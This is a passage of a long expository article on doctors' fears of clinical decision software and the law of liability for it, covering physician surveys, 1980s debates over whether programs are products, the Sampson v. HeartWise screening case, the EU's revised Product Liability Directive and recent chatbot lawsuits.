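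The doctor's explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the Stanford physicians had expected trouble from systems that were just as unfamiliar, and the Italian physician who worried about judges also worked at a hospital without such a system. Doctors may base their fears of an unfamiliar system on troubles they already know. American doctors in 1980 knew about malpractice suits and federal reviewers. In Lanzhou, a construction crew had cut the hospital's optical fibre the year before, leaving staff unable to retrieve registrations or prescribe medicine. Several interviewees there worried that AI would fail when the power or network did.

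The interviews were not anonymous, and Zhu and colleagues warn that people may have given the answers they thought acceptable. A doctor might not want to talk about lawsuits with a researcher who gained access through senior colleagues.

### Why the percentages do not form a trend

These surveys can't be used to tell whether doctors' fears rose or fell over time, because their questions were too different. Teach and Shortliffe asked doctors to predict an effect, Theilen and colleagues asked whether liability was clear, and the AMA asked for a ranking of possible reforms. Answers about whether the law is clear don't measure fear of it, since a doctor could think the law perfectly clear and still be frightened of it.

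The respondents differ just as much. Of the 215 British and Italian clinicians whom Curiello and colleagues surveyed in 2025, 39 per cent were nurses and 35 per cent were doctors, whereas the 2020 survey covered only senior British physicians. Malpractice law also varies between countries, so a German anaesthetist and an American surgeon are judging different legal risks. Theilen and colleagues' invitation reached 38,965 email addresses and their survey had 510 respondents, so at most 1.3 per cent of recipients completed it. People interested in AI were probably more likely to do so.

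The respondents also had different technologies in mind. In 1980 the subject was a program like MYCIN. Among Theilen and colleagues' respondents, 68 per cent had come across self-adjusting ventilators, but only 13 per cent had come across decision support systems. Much of what doctors in the AMA's 2026 survey call AI is not a clinical decision system. Their most common use of it was summarising research and standards of care (39 per cent), while 17 per cent used it to assist diagnosis.

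Curiello and colleagues repeated the 2020 British survey but changed the format of some questions. The British survey let respondents tick up to three answers to these questions, while the repeat asked respondents to rate each statement separately. If every doctor considered legal risk the fourth most serious problem, nobody would tick it under the old format, but under the new one everyone might agree that it was a problem. Curiello and colleagues therefore compare the order of concerns, not the scores.

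The AMA's own figures are also hard to compare across years. Its *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) reported that 81 per cent of physicians used AI, up from 38 per cent in 2023. But the 81 per cent includes 9 per cent who were unsure which AI uses their practice offered, an answer that was not available in 2023. The other 72 per cent named at least one use, from a slightly longer list than in 2023. Use has clearly grown a lot, but these figures exaggerate the growth somewhat. If two questions about use are this hard to compare, there is little hope of measuring how doctors' fear changed between 1980 and 2026.

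### Control by colleagues, hospitals and insurers

The fear of government control has mostly dropped out of the research. Zhu and colleagues tested seven factors that might discourage or encourage doctors, including a threat to their professional autonomy but not government control. Neither Theilen and colleagues nor Curiello and colleagues report results on it. Ackerhans and colleagues discuss control at length, but they mean clinicians' own control over decisions and over their relationships with patients. Some clinicians in their review thought decision systems reduced this control, while others thought the systems increased it.

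A surgeon at one of the Italian hospitals worried about control by nurses, who might notice when a doctor departed from the system's advice and say that the doctor had made a mistake. A nurse at another hospital was glad of the chance to check prescriptions and said that most doctors did not mind. The system would probably both weaken doctors' authority, as the surgeon feared, and help nurses catch errors.

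The later questionnaires leave out government control, so their results cannot show whether doctors still worry about it. Many of these studies also come from countries where the state pays for most health care. It would be odd to ask a British consultant who already works for the National Health Service (NHS) whether these systems would increase government control.

Where government appears in the recent surveys, it is usually as a source of protection. American physicians ranked more FDA oversight of AI devices third among the AMA's seven actions. When asked who should set quality standards for AI decision systems, 31 per cent of Curiello and colleagues' respondents chose the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which writes treatment guidance for the NHS, and 28 per cent chose NHS England, which then ran the English service. However, all seven of the AMA's options were new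 rules or frameworks, so physicians who wanted no government involvement could not say so. Device oversight also regulates software rather than how doctors practise.

American doctors' worries about control now often concern insurers. Under prior authorization, an insurer pays for a treatment only if the doctor gets its approval first. *How AI is leading to more prior authorization denials* (Lubell, 2025) reports an AMA survey in which 61 per cent of physicians feared that insurers' use of unregulated AI was increasing denials. The AMA's *Prior authorization reform pledge falls short with physicians* describes a later survey of 1,000 physicians, in which six in ten were concerned that AI might raise denial rates further. Three-quarters said that denials had already risen over the past five years, and only 24 per cent said that suitably qualified clinicians consistently reviewed denials on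 medical grounds.

The AMA campaigns against prior authorization, and these are doctors' impressions rather than counts of denied claims. Still, the complaint resembles the one doctors made about federal reviewers in the 1970s. Rules on insurers' AI came only fifth in the AMA's 2026 ranking, but that question was about what would persuade doctors to trust and adopt AI, and an insurer can use its software on a doctor's request whether or not the doctor trusts it.

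## The legal debate of the 1980s over who would be sued

When physicians around Stanford predicted in 1980 that patients would blame consultation systems for errors, it was unclear what a patient could do in court. Bigelow (1977) had asked whether there was both a duty to use computers and liability for using them, and noted that no court had explicitly said so. By 1990, few claims over harm from defective software had gone to court, according to *Software Product Liability* (Levy and Bell, 1990), although a bug in a radiation machine had already killed two people and seriously injured several others. Lawyers and doctors therefore argued from older cases about broken needles, flight charts and a cookbook.

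In *Expert System Liability*, a message to an online discussion list, Cole (1987) wrote that the patient's lawyer would sue everybody involved, because the law did not clearly identify who was liable. It was harder to work out who would end up paying. That depended largely on whether a program was a product or a service, since under strict product liability the patient would not have to prove that anyone had been careless.

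### Is a program a product?

In *Liability for Personal Injuries Caused by Defective Medical Computer Programs* (1981), Vincent Brannigan, a lawyer, and Ruth Dayhoff, a doctor at a veterans' hospital, predicted that courts would treat medical programs as products and hold their makers strictly liable for defects that injured patients. They also warned that a court might regard a hospital as the manufacturer or distributor of a program, with the same liability.

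One of their precedents was a 1981 ruling against Jeppesen, a publisher of flight charts. The court found its chart defective because the graphic presentation was misleading, even though the information was accurate. Levy and Bell describe two later rulings of the same kind. In one, a publisher was strictly liable for a faulty landing procedure even though the government had supplied the information. By analogy, a developer could not escape liability by pointing out that medical experts had supplied the program's rules.

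But courts did not treat all published instructions this way. In a 1977 Florida case, a woman was poisoned by an exotic ingredient in a cookbook recipe, and the court refused to treat the book's information as a product. A program like MYCIN resembled both the chart and the cookbook. It was probably closer to the chart, because a doctor would use it as a tool for a particular decision, but much of its content could also have appeared in a textbook.

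Miller, Schaffner and Meisel (1985), in *Ethical and Legal Issues Related to the Use of Computer Programs*, listed the legal status of an advice program among several questions that had few if any definitive answers, and did not take a side. Another was whether programs could communicate well enough to prevent harmful misunderstandings. Such misunderstandings also matter for liability, because a doctor may misread a question on the screen and get bad advice from a program that is working as its designers intended.

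Mortimer (1989), in *Computer-Aided Medicine*, proposed a compromise. The maker of a mass-produced program would be strictly liable for manufacturing defects, meaning faults that made the program differ from its design. Negligence would govern design mistakes, programs built for one customer, and the doctor's use of the advice.

### Four tests

Mortimer drew on four tests for telling products from services, several of them from Brannigan and Dayhoff. The first was tangibility. A product is a physical thing with a value of its own, while a service may leave only a record, such as a written report. A diskette is physical but worth very little without the ideas stored on it. Mortimer concluded that medical programs fell into a grey area on this test.

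Ownership was a clearer test of whether a program was a product or a service, but not a very convincing one. People can possess products, and a program sold for home use looked like a product, much as a food processor is. A hospital program looked more like part of a service, because the doctor or hospital possessed it and the injured patient might never have seen it. But a patient does not own the dentist's needle either, and a New Jersey court had still concluded that the manufacturer should be held responsible for a defective one.

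One argument for treating a program as a product was that its defects could be corrected. A programmer can fix a program after selling it, much as an engineer can repair a machine, whereas a surgeon can perform a second operation but cannot repair the first.

The most useful test was the method of distribution, because it related to the reasons for strict liability. Mortimer borrowed a comparison with buying a suit. A tailor makes one suit for one customer, while a factory sells thousands off the rack. A company that sells thousands of copies of a program can add a little to the price of each to cover the cost of injuries, but one that builds a program for a single hospital cannot. Mortimer compared the program a doctor uses in treating a patient to a ready-made suit that is altered to fit, because its use mixes the sale of a product with a professional service.

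Courts had already used similar reasoning in contract disputes over software. Levy and Bell describe a Wisconsin case in which a company had paid $59,828 for a custom program, including $55,968 for labour and support. The court decided that the contract was mainly for services. Another court treated software as goods even though the seller also trained staff, made repairs and supplied upgrades. These rulings concerned the law of sales, so they are only limited evidence of how a court would have ruled on an injured patient's claim.

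Even if the program counted as a product, the patient would still have had to prove a defect. Frank, in *What AI Practitioners Should Know about the Law Part Two*, asked whether a wrong diagnosis was enough to prove one. A doctor's diagnosis only has to be reasonable. It would be odd to demand perfection from a program doing the same job, and the Stanford doctors had not demanded it.

Insurance was another difficulty. *Removing some impediments to development of America's third and fourth-generation health care* found Brannigan and Dayhoff's case for strict liability persuasive but warned that makers might be unable to insure themselves. Society might then have to choose between reducing patients' chance of compensation and doing without some computer-assisted care. Mortimer added that large companies could cover their own losses, while smaller ones might have to leave the market.

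### A missing question about allergies

Suppose that a company sells the same antibiotic program to hundreds of hospitals. At one of them, a nurse reads the program's questions to a patient, but a coding error keeps the question about drug allergies from appearing on the screen. The program still prints a recommendation marked "allergies checked", and the doctor who receives it prescribes penicillin. The patient, who would have mentioned her allergy if the nurse had asked, has a severe reaction.

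To win a negligence case against the doctor, the patient has to show that a competent doctor would not have relied on the printout. The doctor has a reasonable defence. In a passage Mortimer quotes, Brannigan and Dayhoff argued that the law could normally require only that a doctor's reliance on a program be reasonable. But asking about allergies before giving penicillin is so basic that an expert might testify that the doctor should have done it personally.

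The patient could also sue the company for negligence, but would have to prove that it was careless in writing or testing the program. Mortimer thought this could require finding one mistake among thousands of bits of information. The patient could not simply ask the jury to infer carelessness from the accident, because complicated programs may contain errors even when programmers take care. In this case carelessness would be fairly easy to prove, since almost any test should have revealed that the question was missing.

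Under strict product liability, the company pays rather than the doctor if the court accepts the program as a product. In *Magrine v. Krasnica* (1967), a New Jersey court refused to hold a dentist strictly liable for a hypodermic needle that broke in a patient's jaw. The dentist was selling professional skill rather than needles, and was no better able than the patient to discover the defect.

The result is less certain if the designers never thought to include the question. This would be a design defect, and the patient would have to show that a better design was reasonably available. Mortimer regarded this as close to an ordinary negligence claim. Adding one question is easy, so the patient would probably succeed. A patient would find it much harder to prove that a program should have given slightly more weight to a rare disease, or even to show whether the designers chose that weight deliberately.

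In disputes about warnings, the doctor counts as a learned intermediary, a doctrine that comes mainly from cases about prescription drugs. A drug company can normally meet its duty to warn by giving adequate information to the doctor, who chooses the drug and talks to the patient. If the program's maker had clearly said in the manual that the program did not check for allergies, it could similarly argue that warning the doctor was enough.

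That argument fails in this example because the printout gave the doctor false information. A general notice that software may contain errors would not help much either. According to legal writing that Mortimer quotes, a warning has to make clear how to use the program safely. Even an adequate warning would not necessarily excuse the coding error, because a patient can separately claim that the product was defective.

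Frank argued more broadly that the doctor should be held responsible. A doctor who blamed a diagnostic program for the wrong treatment would be admitting that the computer had been allowed to act as a doctor. Doctors had to accept complete responsibility for professional misjudgement in return for the exclusive right to practise medicine. This argument goes too far for the allergy case, where the doctor made no judgement about allergies because the printout listed the check as done.

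Frank thought the doctor might sue the developer to recover the money paid to the patient. However, strict liability usually covers physical injury and damage to property, and the doctor would have lost only money. The doctor would therefore have to prove negligence, which would be difficult if the developer had tested the program reasonably and stated its limits. So even when the program caused the mistake, the doctor could fail to recover the money.

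### Changing the facts

Suppose the doctor could have noticed the problem because the patient's chart had a red allergy label on the front. The doctor was then probably negligent. Mortimer reports that Brannigan and Dayhoff compared medical programs to navigational charts, which a professional may trust for accurate data but must not follow blindly. The company would argue that the doctor's failure was the real cause of the injury. But the missing question also contributed, and a court could make both the doctor and the company pay.

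If the company had built the program for this hospital alone, Mortimer would treat its work as a service, and the patient would have to prove that the company was careless. This is hard on the patient, whose injury is the same either way and who does not know how many copies of the program exist. Brannigan and Dayhoff reasoned that a hospital whose own staff wrote the program would be its manufacturer, and Mortimer saw no reason to treat it differently from any other manufacturer.

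The simplest case is a patient who uses a mass-produced program at home, with no doctor to sue for malpractice or to receive the maker's warning as a "learned intermediary". Such programs were not yet in use, but Mortimer imagined one that suggested an antihistamine to someone with breathing problems without asking about asthma, thyroid disease or diabetes. The maker would probably be strictly liable if a manufacturing defect caused the harm, although it might argue that the patient had misused the program or accepted the risk.

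### The duty to use a computer

A doctor could avoid all these problems by never consulting a program, but this also carried a legal risk. Averill (1984), in *Computers in the Courtroom*, suggested that courts might require physicians to consult diagnostic computers once these were ready for clinical use, and the usual precedent for such a duty was a case about two tugboats.

In March 1928, the tugs *Hooper* and *Montrose* left Norfolk, Virginia, for New York, each towing three coal barges. They passed a sheltered anchorage at the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather around midnight on 8 March. The wind rose to a gale the next day, and each tug lost the last barge in its tow. Hand (1932) writes in *The T. J. Hooper* that the trial judge found the tugs unseaworthy because they had no radios to receive weather warnings, which should have sent them into shelter. The barges were also unseaworthy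 because they leaked and their pumps failed, so the tugs' owner had to pay only half the damages for each lost barge.

The appeal court agreed. In a passage that Whitney reproduces, Judge Learned Hand wrote that courts must ultimately decide what precautions are required, and that with some precautions "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Lawyers often cite the case for the rule that following an industry's custom is no defence. Hand did state that principle, but he also found that there was no custom about radios, since some tugs had them and some did not. The court could therefore side with the more careful members of the industry without condemning all of it.

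A shipping case is weak authority for doctors, because courts give so much weight to medical custom. The closest medical equivalent was *Helling v. Carey* (1974). *The Effect of the Information Age on Physicians' Professional Liability* (Kibble-Smith and Hafner, 1986) discusses it at length. An eye specialist had not tested a patient for glaucoma, a disease that can cause blindness. At most one in 25,000 people under 40 had the disease, and the profession did not routinely test patients of that age. The Washington Supreme Court still found the doctor negligent, because the test was simple, painless and inexpensive. The state legislature then passed a law that seemed to restore the profession's own standard, but in 1979 the court held that its approach in *Helling* still applied.

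Kibble-Smith and Hafner connected these cases with a doctor's duty to keep up with medical knowledge. In 1940, a Virginia court found a doctor negligent after a drug blinded a patient, because the doctor had pamphlets from the manufacturer warning of this danger. In a 1970 Colorado case, also about a drug and blindness, the court did not hold the doctor responsible as a matter of law, because the medical literature had reported no serious complications. Computer searches would make it harder for doctors to say they could not have known about a danger.

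Kibble-Smith and Hafner describe an Atlanta doctor who spent 30 seconds searching a medical database for the cause of a teenage boy's numb chin. The search found one article, which linked this rare symptom to malignant tumours. A scan then revealed a fast-growing lymphoma, and the boy began chemotherapy within 48 hours. Kibble-Smith and Hafner thought a court might one day find a specialist negligent for failing to run such a search when the case called for one. They also worried about "defensive research", searches that doctors would run mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

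A literature search only finds articles, while a clinical decision system recommends what to do about a particular patient. A duty to search the literature would not automatically create a duty to consult a decision system, much less to follow its advice. But a patient's lawyer could easily argue that a doctor who should have spent half a minute on a search should also have spent half a minute on a diagnostic program.

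### Was the doctor exposed either way?

Under these arguments, a patient could sue a doctor for following a program's bad advice, for overriding its good advice, or for not using it at all. The Italian physician who later called decision systems a double-edged sword had much the same worry. To win any of these suits, however, the patient would have to prove that the doctor had acted unreasonably.

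The two risks are also unlikely to be severe for the same program. A doctor who follows a program known to be reliable will seldom be negligent, even when it turns out to be wrong, and a doctor can safely ignore a program known to be unreliable. The difficult cases are programs good enough for an expert witness to recommend but not good enough for a doctor to trust without checking.

Most programs in the 1980s did not perform nearly well enough for doctors to have a legal duty to use them. Mortimer describes a test of INTERNIST, a diagnostic program with information on about 500 diseases, on 19 published cases containing 43 diagnostic problems. The program solved 25 of them, the patients' own doctors 28 and clinical experts 35. It would have been hard to convince a jury that a doctor was negligent for not consulting a program that did slightly worse than ordinary doctors. It was much easier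 to argue that tugs should carry radio sets, because the sets were cheap and reasonably reliable, and some tugs already had them.

The patient would also have to prove that using the program would have prevented the injury. The tugs would have received the weather reports and could have sought shelter, but a diagnostic program might have listed the right disease fourth, and the doctor might reasonably have rejected that diagnosis.

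The legal risk was therefore smaller than it sounded, and the Stanford physicians had good reason not to expect serious trouble. But even a doctor who won would have to go through a lawsuit. Jurors would also know what had happened to the patient, so a printout with the correct diagnosis might look much more convincing to them than it had to the doctor. Good notes explaining why the doctor rejected the advice would help, but they would also prove that the doctor had seen it.

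### Software as a product today

American courts have begun to decide whether AI software is a product, though the best-known ruling does not involve doctors. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used its chatbot app heavily, claiming that the app was defectively designed. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company replied that product liability did not apply because the app was software and not a tangible good. This argument relied on the same tangibility test that Brannigan and Dayhoff had discussed more than 40 years earlier.

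On 21 May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed the claim to proceed. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* explains that the judge found the app was a product if the alleged defect lay in its design, but not if the complaint was about the ideas or expressions within it. This is similar to the old distinction between the flight chart and the cookbook. A program's failure to ask about allergies looks like a design defect. But if a program accurately repeated a wrong dose from a textbook, the developer could argue that the patient's complaint was about an idea.

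The ruling is limited evidence of how a medical case would end, because it came from a single trial judge at an early stage, when the court assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that early victories like this one might give plaintiffs false hope. A wrongful-death suit in Alabama over heart-screening software is much closer to what lawyers imagined in the 1980s.

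The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on a hospital's own computer or over the internet. The directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to cover older ones. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, and information by itself is still not a product.

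An injured patient in the EU will have to prove a defect, harm and a causal link between them, but not that the developer was careless. Under the directive, a court can order the developer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient has shown that the defect or link is likely. The developer can also be liable for defects caused by later updates under its control.

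In the allergy example, it would no longer matter much whether the program was custom-built or sold to hundreds of hospitals. A hospital that wrote its own program could also count as the manufacturer, because the directive's definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. The doctor's liability still depends on each country's malpractice law. A patient who can sue the developer more easily may have less reason to sue the doctor, but the directive does not prevent the patient from suing both.

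## A wrongful-death suit over heart-screening software

Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* reproduces an Alabama Supreme Court opinion of 26 May 2023 (docket SC-2022-0847). A man had died weeks after a screening program rated measurements of his heart as normal, and his widow sued the program's developer, the clinic that used it and the two doctors who owned the clinic. The justices rejected her negligence claim against the developer for several reasons, including a clause that left medical decisions to the clinic.

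### The screening and the death

Lowell Sampson died in December 2014, aged 56, of right ventricular dysplasia, a heart defect present from birth. His family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. His daughter Amanda, a nurse, recommended a HeartWise clinic in Albertville, Alabama. Her brother Joshua, 29, went there on 21 August 2015, as did his wife Alicia and his mother Michelle.

A company called Isaac Health ran the clinic. Its owners were two family doctors, William Nixon and Jeffrey Saylor, and it had a licence to use a screening program from HeartWise, a developer in Texas. The program worked like this:

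1. Clinic staff gave the patient up to 31 tests. These included an electrocardiogram (EKG), which records the heart's electrical activity, and an ultrasound scan of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber.
2. The clinic sent the results to HeartWise's headquarters, where employees entered them into the software.
3. The software compared the results with protocols that a University of Minnesota doctor had developed, and generated a report marking each one normal or abnormal.
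4. HeartWise returned the report to the clinic. No doctor at HeartWise reviewed it.

Saylor read Sampson's EKG himself and found it normal. The clinic's ultrasound technician measured the left ventricle, and the software rated those measurements normal too. Saylor later testified that he did not believe HeartWise received the images, and that no one interpreted the ultrasound film before Sampson died.

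Saylor reviewed the report, and on 18 September a nurse practitioner went through it with Sampson and his mother. The report recommended follow-up on his weight, diet, smoking, sleep and anxiety. According to his mother, Sampson asked whether he was healthy and could go on with his life, and the nurse practitioner said yes without suggesting any more heart tests. On 5 October he collapsed at home while working on a construction project and died that day. A private autopsy found that hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inborn thickening of the heart muscle and a different disease from his father's, had fatally disturbed his heart's rhythm.

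### The claims and the ruling

Alicia Sampson sued in September 2017. She accused HeartWise and the two doctors of negligence and claimed that Isaac Health was also liable for it. She also accused HeartWise and Isaac Health of fraud in their advertising. She did not bring a product liability claim, so the court never had to decide whether the program was a product.

In September 2022, four days before the trial date, the judge granted summary judgment to all the defendants. Summary judgment ends a claim without a trial, usually because the evidence could not support the claim. The Supreme Court reversed part of that decision.

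| Claim | Decision on appeal | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence by Nixon, Saylor and Isaac Health | Revived | They had never requested summary judgment on it |
| Fraud by HeartWise | Revived | A jury could find that HeartWise's website helped persuade Sampson to go |
| Fraud by Isaac Health | Rejected | Sampson saw the clinic's sign and brochures only after arriving for his appointment |
| Negligence by HeartWise | Rejected | Several, including the licence and a lack of evidence |

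The justices sent back the negligence claim against the doctors without considering whether the doctors should have ordered more tests. The doctors' lawyers had joined HeartWise's motion only on fraud, and they admitted on appeal that they had never moved for summary judgment on negligence. Two of the nine justices dissented because Alicia Sampson had not first pointed out the mistake to the trial judge. One of her experts, a family doctor, thought the EKG could be read as normal, but another, the cardiologist Joseph Salloum, thought the recording was too poor to interpret.

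The fraud claim against HeartWise depended on whether Sampson had relied on its advertising. His mother testified that the family had probably looked at the website together before booking, but she also thought he would have gone on his sister's advice alone. Eight justices found this enough evidence for the claim to go to a jury. Justice Cook disagreed, noting that a clinic form had asked Sampson how he heard about the clinic, and he answered "Sister" and did not mark the box for the internet. The court did not consider whether the advertising was false or had caused the death, because the defendants had not raised those points before the trial judge.

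### Did the licence protect the developer?

Bettelheim (2026) reported in the Axios article *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The court did rely on a licence clause under which Isaac Health "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". But Bettelheim left out the court's other reasons for rejecting the negligence claim, as well as the revived fraud claim, which HeartWise could still have lost.

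All nine justices agreed to reject that claim. The main opinion gives these reasons:

- **The doctors' responsibilities:** The complaint accused HeartWise of misreading the tests, missing the diagnosis and failing to refer Sampson to a cardiologist. Under the licence, these tasks belonged to the doctors.
- **HeartWise's responsibilities:** HeartWise had to enter the data correctly and have accurate protocols in its software. The complaint did not allege that it had failed to do either, and there was no evidence that it had.
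- **Design:** On appeal, Alicia Sampson argued that HeartWise had chosen inadequate tests. She had not alleged negligent design in her complaint, and her experts had not testified to it. Salloum had said outright that he was not criticising HeartWise.
- **Medical liability law:** A special Alabama statute governs claims about bad medical care. Both sides agreed that it did not cover HeartWise, which was not a health care provider.

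The point about accurate protocols matters most for other developers. The court accepted that a material mistake in a report could foreseeably injure a patient. If the software had rated an abnormal measurement as normal, and the widow had alleged and proved this, the clause might not have protected HeartWise.

Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, also simplify the case. They write that the software wrongly classified Sampson as normal, and that the case could go to trial because the doctors allegedly should have scrutinised the result or reached the right decision themselves. But neither of the widow's experts testified that the report should have flagged a problem based on the tests performed, and the claim against the doctors survived for a purely procedural reason.

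### How the clause affected a patient who never signed it

A contract normally binds only the people who make it. Sampson had not signed the licence, so he had not given up any right to sue HeartWise. The clause mattered because his widow had to show that HeartWise owed him a duty of care, and the court used the licence to determine what work HeartWise had taken on.

Her main precedent was a 1999 Alabama case in which a motel vending machine electrocuted a child. The parents had evidence that the distributor had agreed with the motel to keep the machine safe, and the court let a jury decide whether the distributor should have foreseen the danger to other people. But a duty that arises from a contract covers only the work the company agreed to do. HeartWise had agreed to process the data and return a report, while the clinic remained in charge of diagnosis.

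If Isaac Health complained that a report had led it to a wrong diagnosis, HeartWise could point to the clause in which the clinic agreed to make its own medical decisions. A separate indemnity clause would normally determine whether either company must reimburse the other for a patient's damages. Mello and Guha suggested that developers should pay for errors in a model's output, and hospitals for poor deployment or misuse. They thought hospitals could win such terms because many developers were competing for their business.

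By October 2026, health systems and leading AI companies disagreed about who would be responsible for AI agents and who would control them. Brian Anderson, the head of the Coalition for Health AI, called this "a standoff" in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026). *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's new liability framework also targets developers' indemnity clauses.

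Patients can be harmed when each side relies on the other. HeartWise left interpretation to the clinic, and the clinic passed on HeartWise's "normal" result although nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film. The licence gave the clinic the final decision but did not ensure that a doctor would look at the film.

Patients could not easily have known about this arrangement. Sampson's mother testified that she and her son both believed the testing would diagnose or rule out a heart condition. The disease they were worried about is named after the right ventricle, but the scan was limited to the left. The widow's family-medicine expert thought they might not have understood that such a scan does not look at other parts of the heart.

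### Who could have prevented the death?

The best argument for the result is that only the clinic examined Sampson. It also had his history forms, his EKG and the ultrasound film, while HeartWise had only the data that the clinic sent. Salloum testified that the program was built for people in their fifties and that Isaac Health should never have used it on a 29-year-old. The clinic could have ordered a full ultrasound scan or sent Sampson to a cardiologist.

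HeartWise compared its program to an X-ray, which a doctor chooses to order and then interprets. Few people would expect the maker of an X-ray machine to pay when a doctor orders the wrong X-ray. If the maker did have to pay, it would need to second-guess doctors about patients it had never seen.

The best argument against the result is that the developer knows far more than doctors do about how its program can fail. HeartWise chose the 31 tests, supplied the protocols, and was better placed than a family doctor to know which patients the program suited. The software was proprietary, so a doctor could not easily check how it reached a "normal" result. The brochure called the screening comprehensive, and the passages the court quotes from it give no age range. The report also commented on Sampson's smoking and sleep, so HeartWise evidently received more than heart measurements and might have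 been able to flag an unsuitable patient. If a developer can leave responsibility to doctors by contract, it has less reason to look for flaws in its program or disclose them.

The argument for the result is stronger on the evidence in this case, because a doctor could have realised, without knowing anything about the software, that a general screening program was wrong for a young man with this family history. The argument would be much weaker if a system misjudged scans from one group of patients for reasons that no doctor could see.

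*Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare's Black Box AI Era* (2024) argues that traditional concepts of human fault work poorly for such opaque systems, and that rules of evidence should make it easier for injured patients to prove their claims. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, point out that scholars have questioned whether a doctor can be a meaningful intermediary when the system's reasoning is hidden. A fraud claim only partly solves this problem, because it does not help a patient who never relied on the developer's advertising.

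### How far one case can go

The ruling binds only Alabama's courts, and no jury had heard the evidence. The negligence ruling in HeartWise's favour depended heavily on what one complaint alleged and what two experts said. Another patient's lawyer could allege from the start that the protocols were inaccurate or the design was bad, or bring a product liability claim, and might get a different result.

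The plaintiffs in *Lowe v. Cerner*, for example, identified a specific fault. Mello and Guha report that the court upheld their claim that a confusing screen design had led doctors to think they had scheduled medication when they had not. Crowell & Moring's *Unhappy consumers will drive the next wave of AI lawsuits* describes what is probably the same dispute, although its account involves monitoring rather than medication. Michael Taylor had surgery at a Virginia hospital that used Cerner's software for medical orders. He argued that a design defect in how the software handled start times had delayed checks on his blood oxygen, so nobody noticed it falling and he suffered brain damage. He settled with the hospital and the doctor before suing Cerner for negligence.

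### What reviews of lawsuits have found

Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software, some of them outside health care. The medical cases fell into three groups:

- **Software that manages care or resources:** Besides *Lowe*, this group includes a suit against an Atlanta hospital for allegedly failing to update the software on a surgical microscope.
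- **Software that doctors consult:** Sampson's case belongs here.
- **Software inside devices:** In one case, a human error while reprogramming an infusion pump led to a lethal dose of morphine.

Patients struggled when they could show that the software had made an error but not which design defect had caused it. Courts also did not seem to distinguish AI from ordinary software, so a ruling about a simple program could affect much more complicated ones. Mello and Guha (2024) call the signals from case law "somewhat faint" in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, their journal article on the same research. Fifty-one decisions are too few to predict how courts will treat a doctor who follows an AI system's advice, especially since many did not involve AI.

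Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Systems for Healthcare*, looked specifically for AI that affected American patients' care. They selected 31 database entries from 2021 to 2024, 12 about legal cases and 19 about reported harms. Some of the legal entries covered the same lawsuit, so there were fewer than 12 separate cases, none of which was a malpractice claim.

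They suggest several reasons. Most doctors were not using AI for clinical decisions; in one survey of more than 1,200 primary care physicians, only 23 per cent used it for decision support. Patients might not know that AI had influenced their treatment. Developers often withdrew poor tools after doctors complained, before anyone sued.

The lack of malpractice claims is weaker evidence than it looks. Sampson's widow brought a malpractice claim over software a clinic had used, but it was not among the 12 entries, perhaps because the databases did not count the program as AI. Mansi and Riedl also say their list is not comprehensive.

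Their results are more informative about control. Eleven of the 12 legal entries concerned clinical decisions, and in all 11 someone other than a doctor had used the AI. Several states had used algorithms to cut or reallocate health benefits, and insurers had used them to deny claims. Some insurers refused to pay for elderly patients' care because an algorithm had predicted a quicker recovery than the patients' doctors expected. In these cases the software had in effect overruled the doctor's judgement, though the doctor was not the one in court.

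*Legal and Ethical Challenges in Integrating AI Into Clinical Practice* analyses 46 cases in which Canadian doctors asked their medical defence organisation for advice about AI between March 2023 and February 2025. These requests show concern about the law rather than lawsuits. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* reports 61 American malpractice cases between 2006 and 2021, with defence verdicts in about 78 per cent of those from 2014 onwards. But a surgeon operates a robot directly, while a clinical decision system gives advice that a doctor can reject.

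### Rulings in 2025 and 2026

No American court seems to have published a ruling in 2025 or 2026 on whether a doctor committed malpractice by following or overriding an AI system. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* notes that there is little case law on injuries from AI tools and no clear framework for claims against their developers.

The better-known recent cases involve chatbots that people used without a doctor. Etkin and Joralemon report that the Character Technologies case settled in January 2026, before any appeals court could review the ruling that the app was a product despite disclaimers in its terms of service. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* describes a complaint that a pastor named Winters filed against OpenAI in July 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT repeatedly assured him that his symptoms were not serious before he suffered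 a nearly fatal blood clot in his lungs. HeartWise pointed to a doctor who made the final decision, but OpenAI cannot do so.

Anderson told Tanner that in most states the health care provider remains liable when a doctor uses an AI tool. He saw a possible sign of change in Utah, where a company called Doctronic is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals and has taken out its own malpractice insurance.

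## Mock trials of doctors who disagreed with a computer

By 1965, a computer project at Massachusetts General Hospital had built a system that warned doctors when they prescribed too large a dose. The doctor then had to change the dose or record a decision to overrule the warning before the patient could have the drug. Vallbona (1965), a doctor in Houston, asked in *Social and Legal Problems of Automation in Medicine* whether the doctor would be legally responsible if the patient then came to harm. Vallbona feared that an "I-told-you-so" computer might deter doctors from taking bold action when a particular patient needed it.

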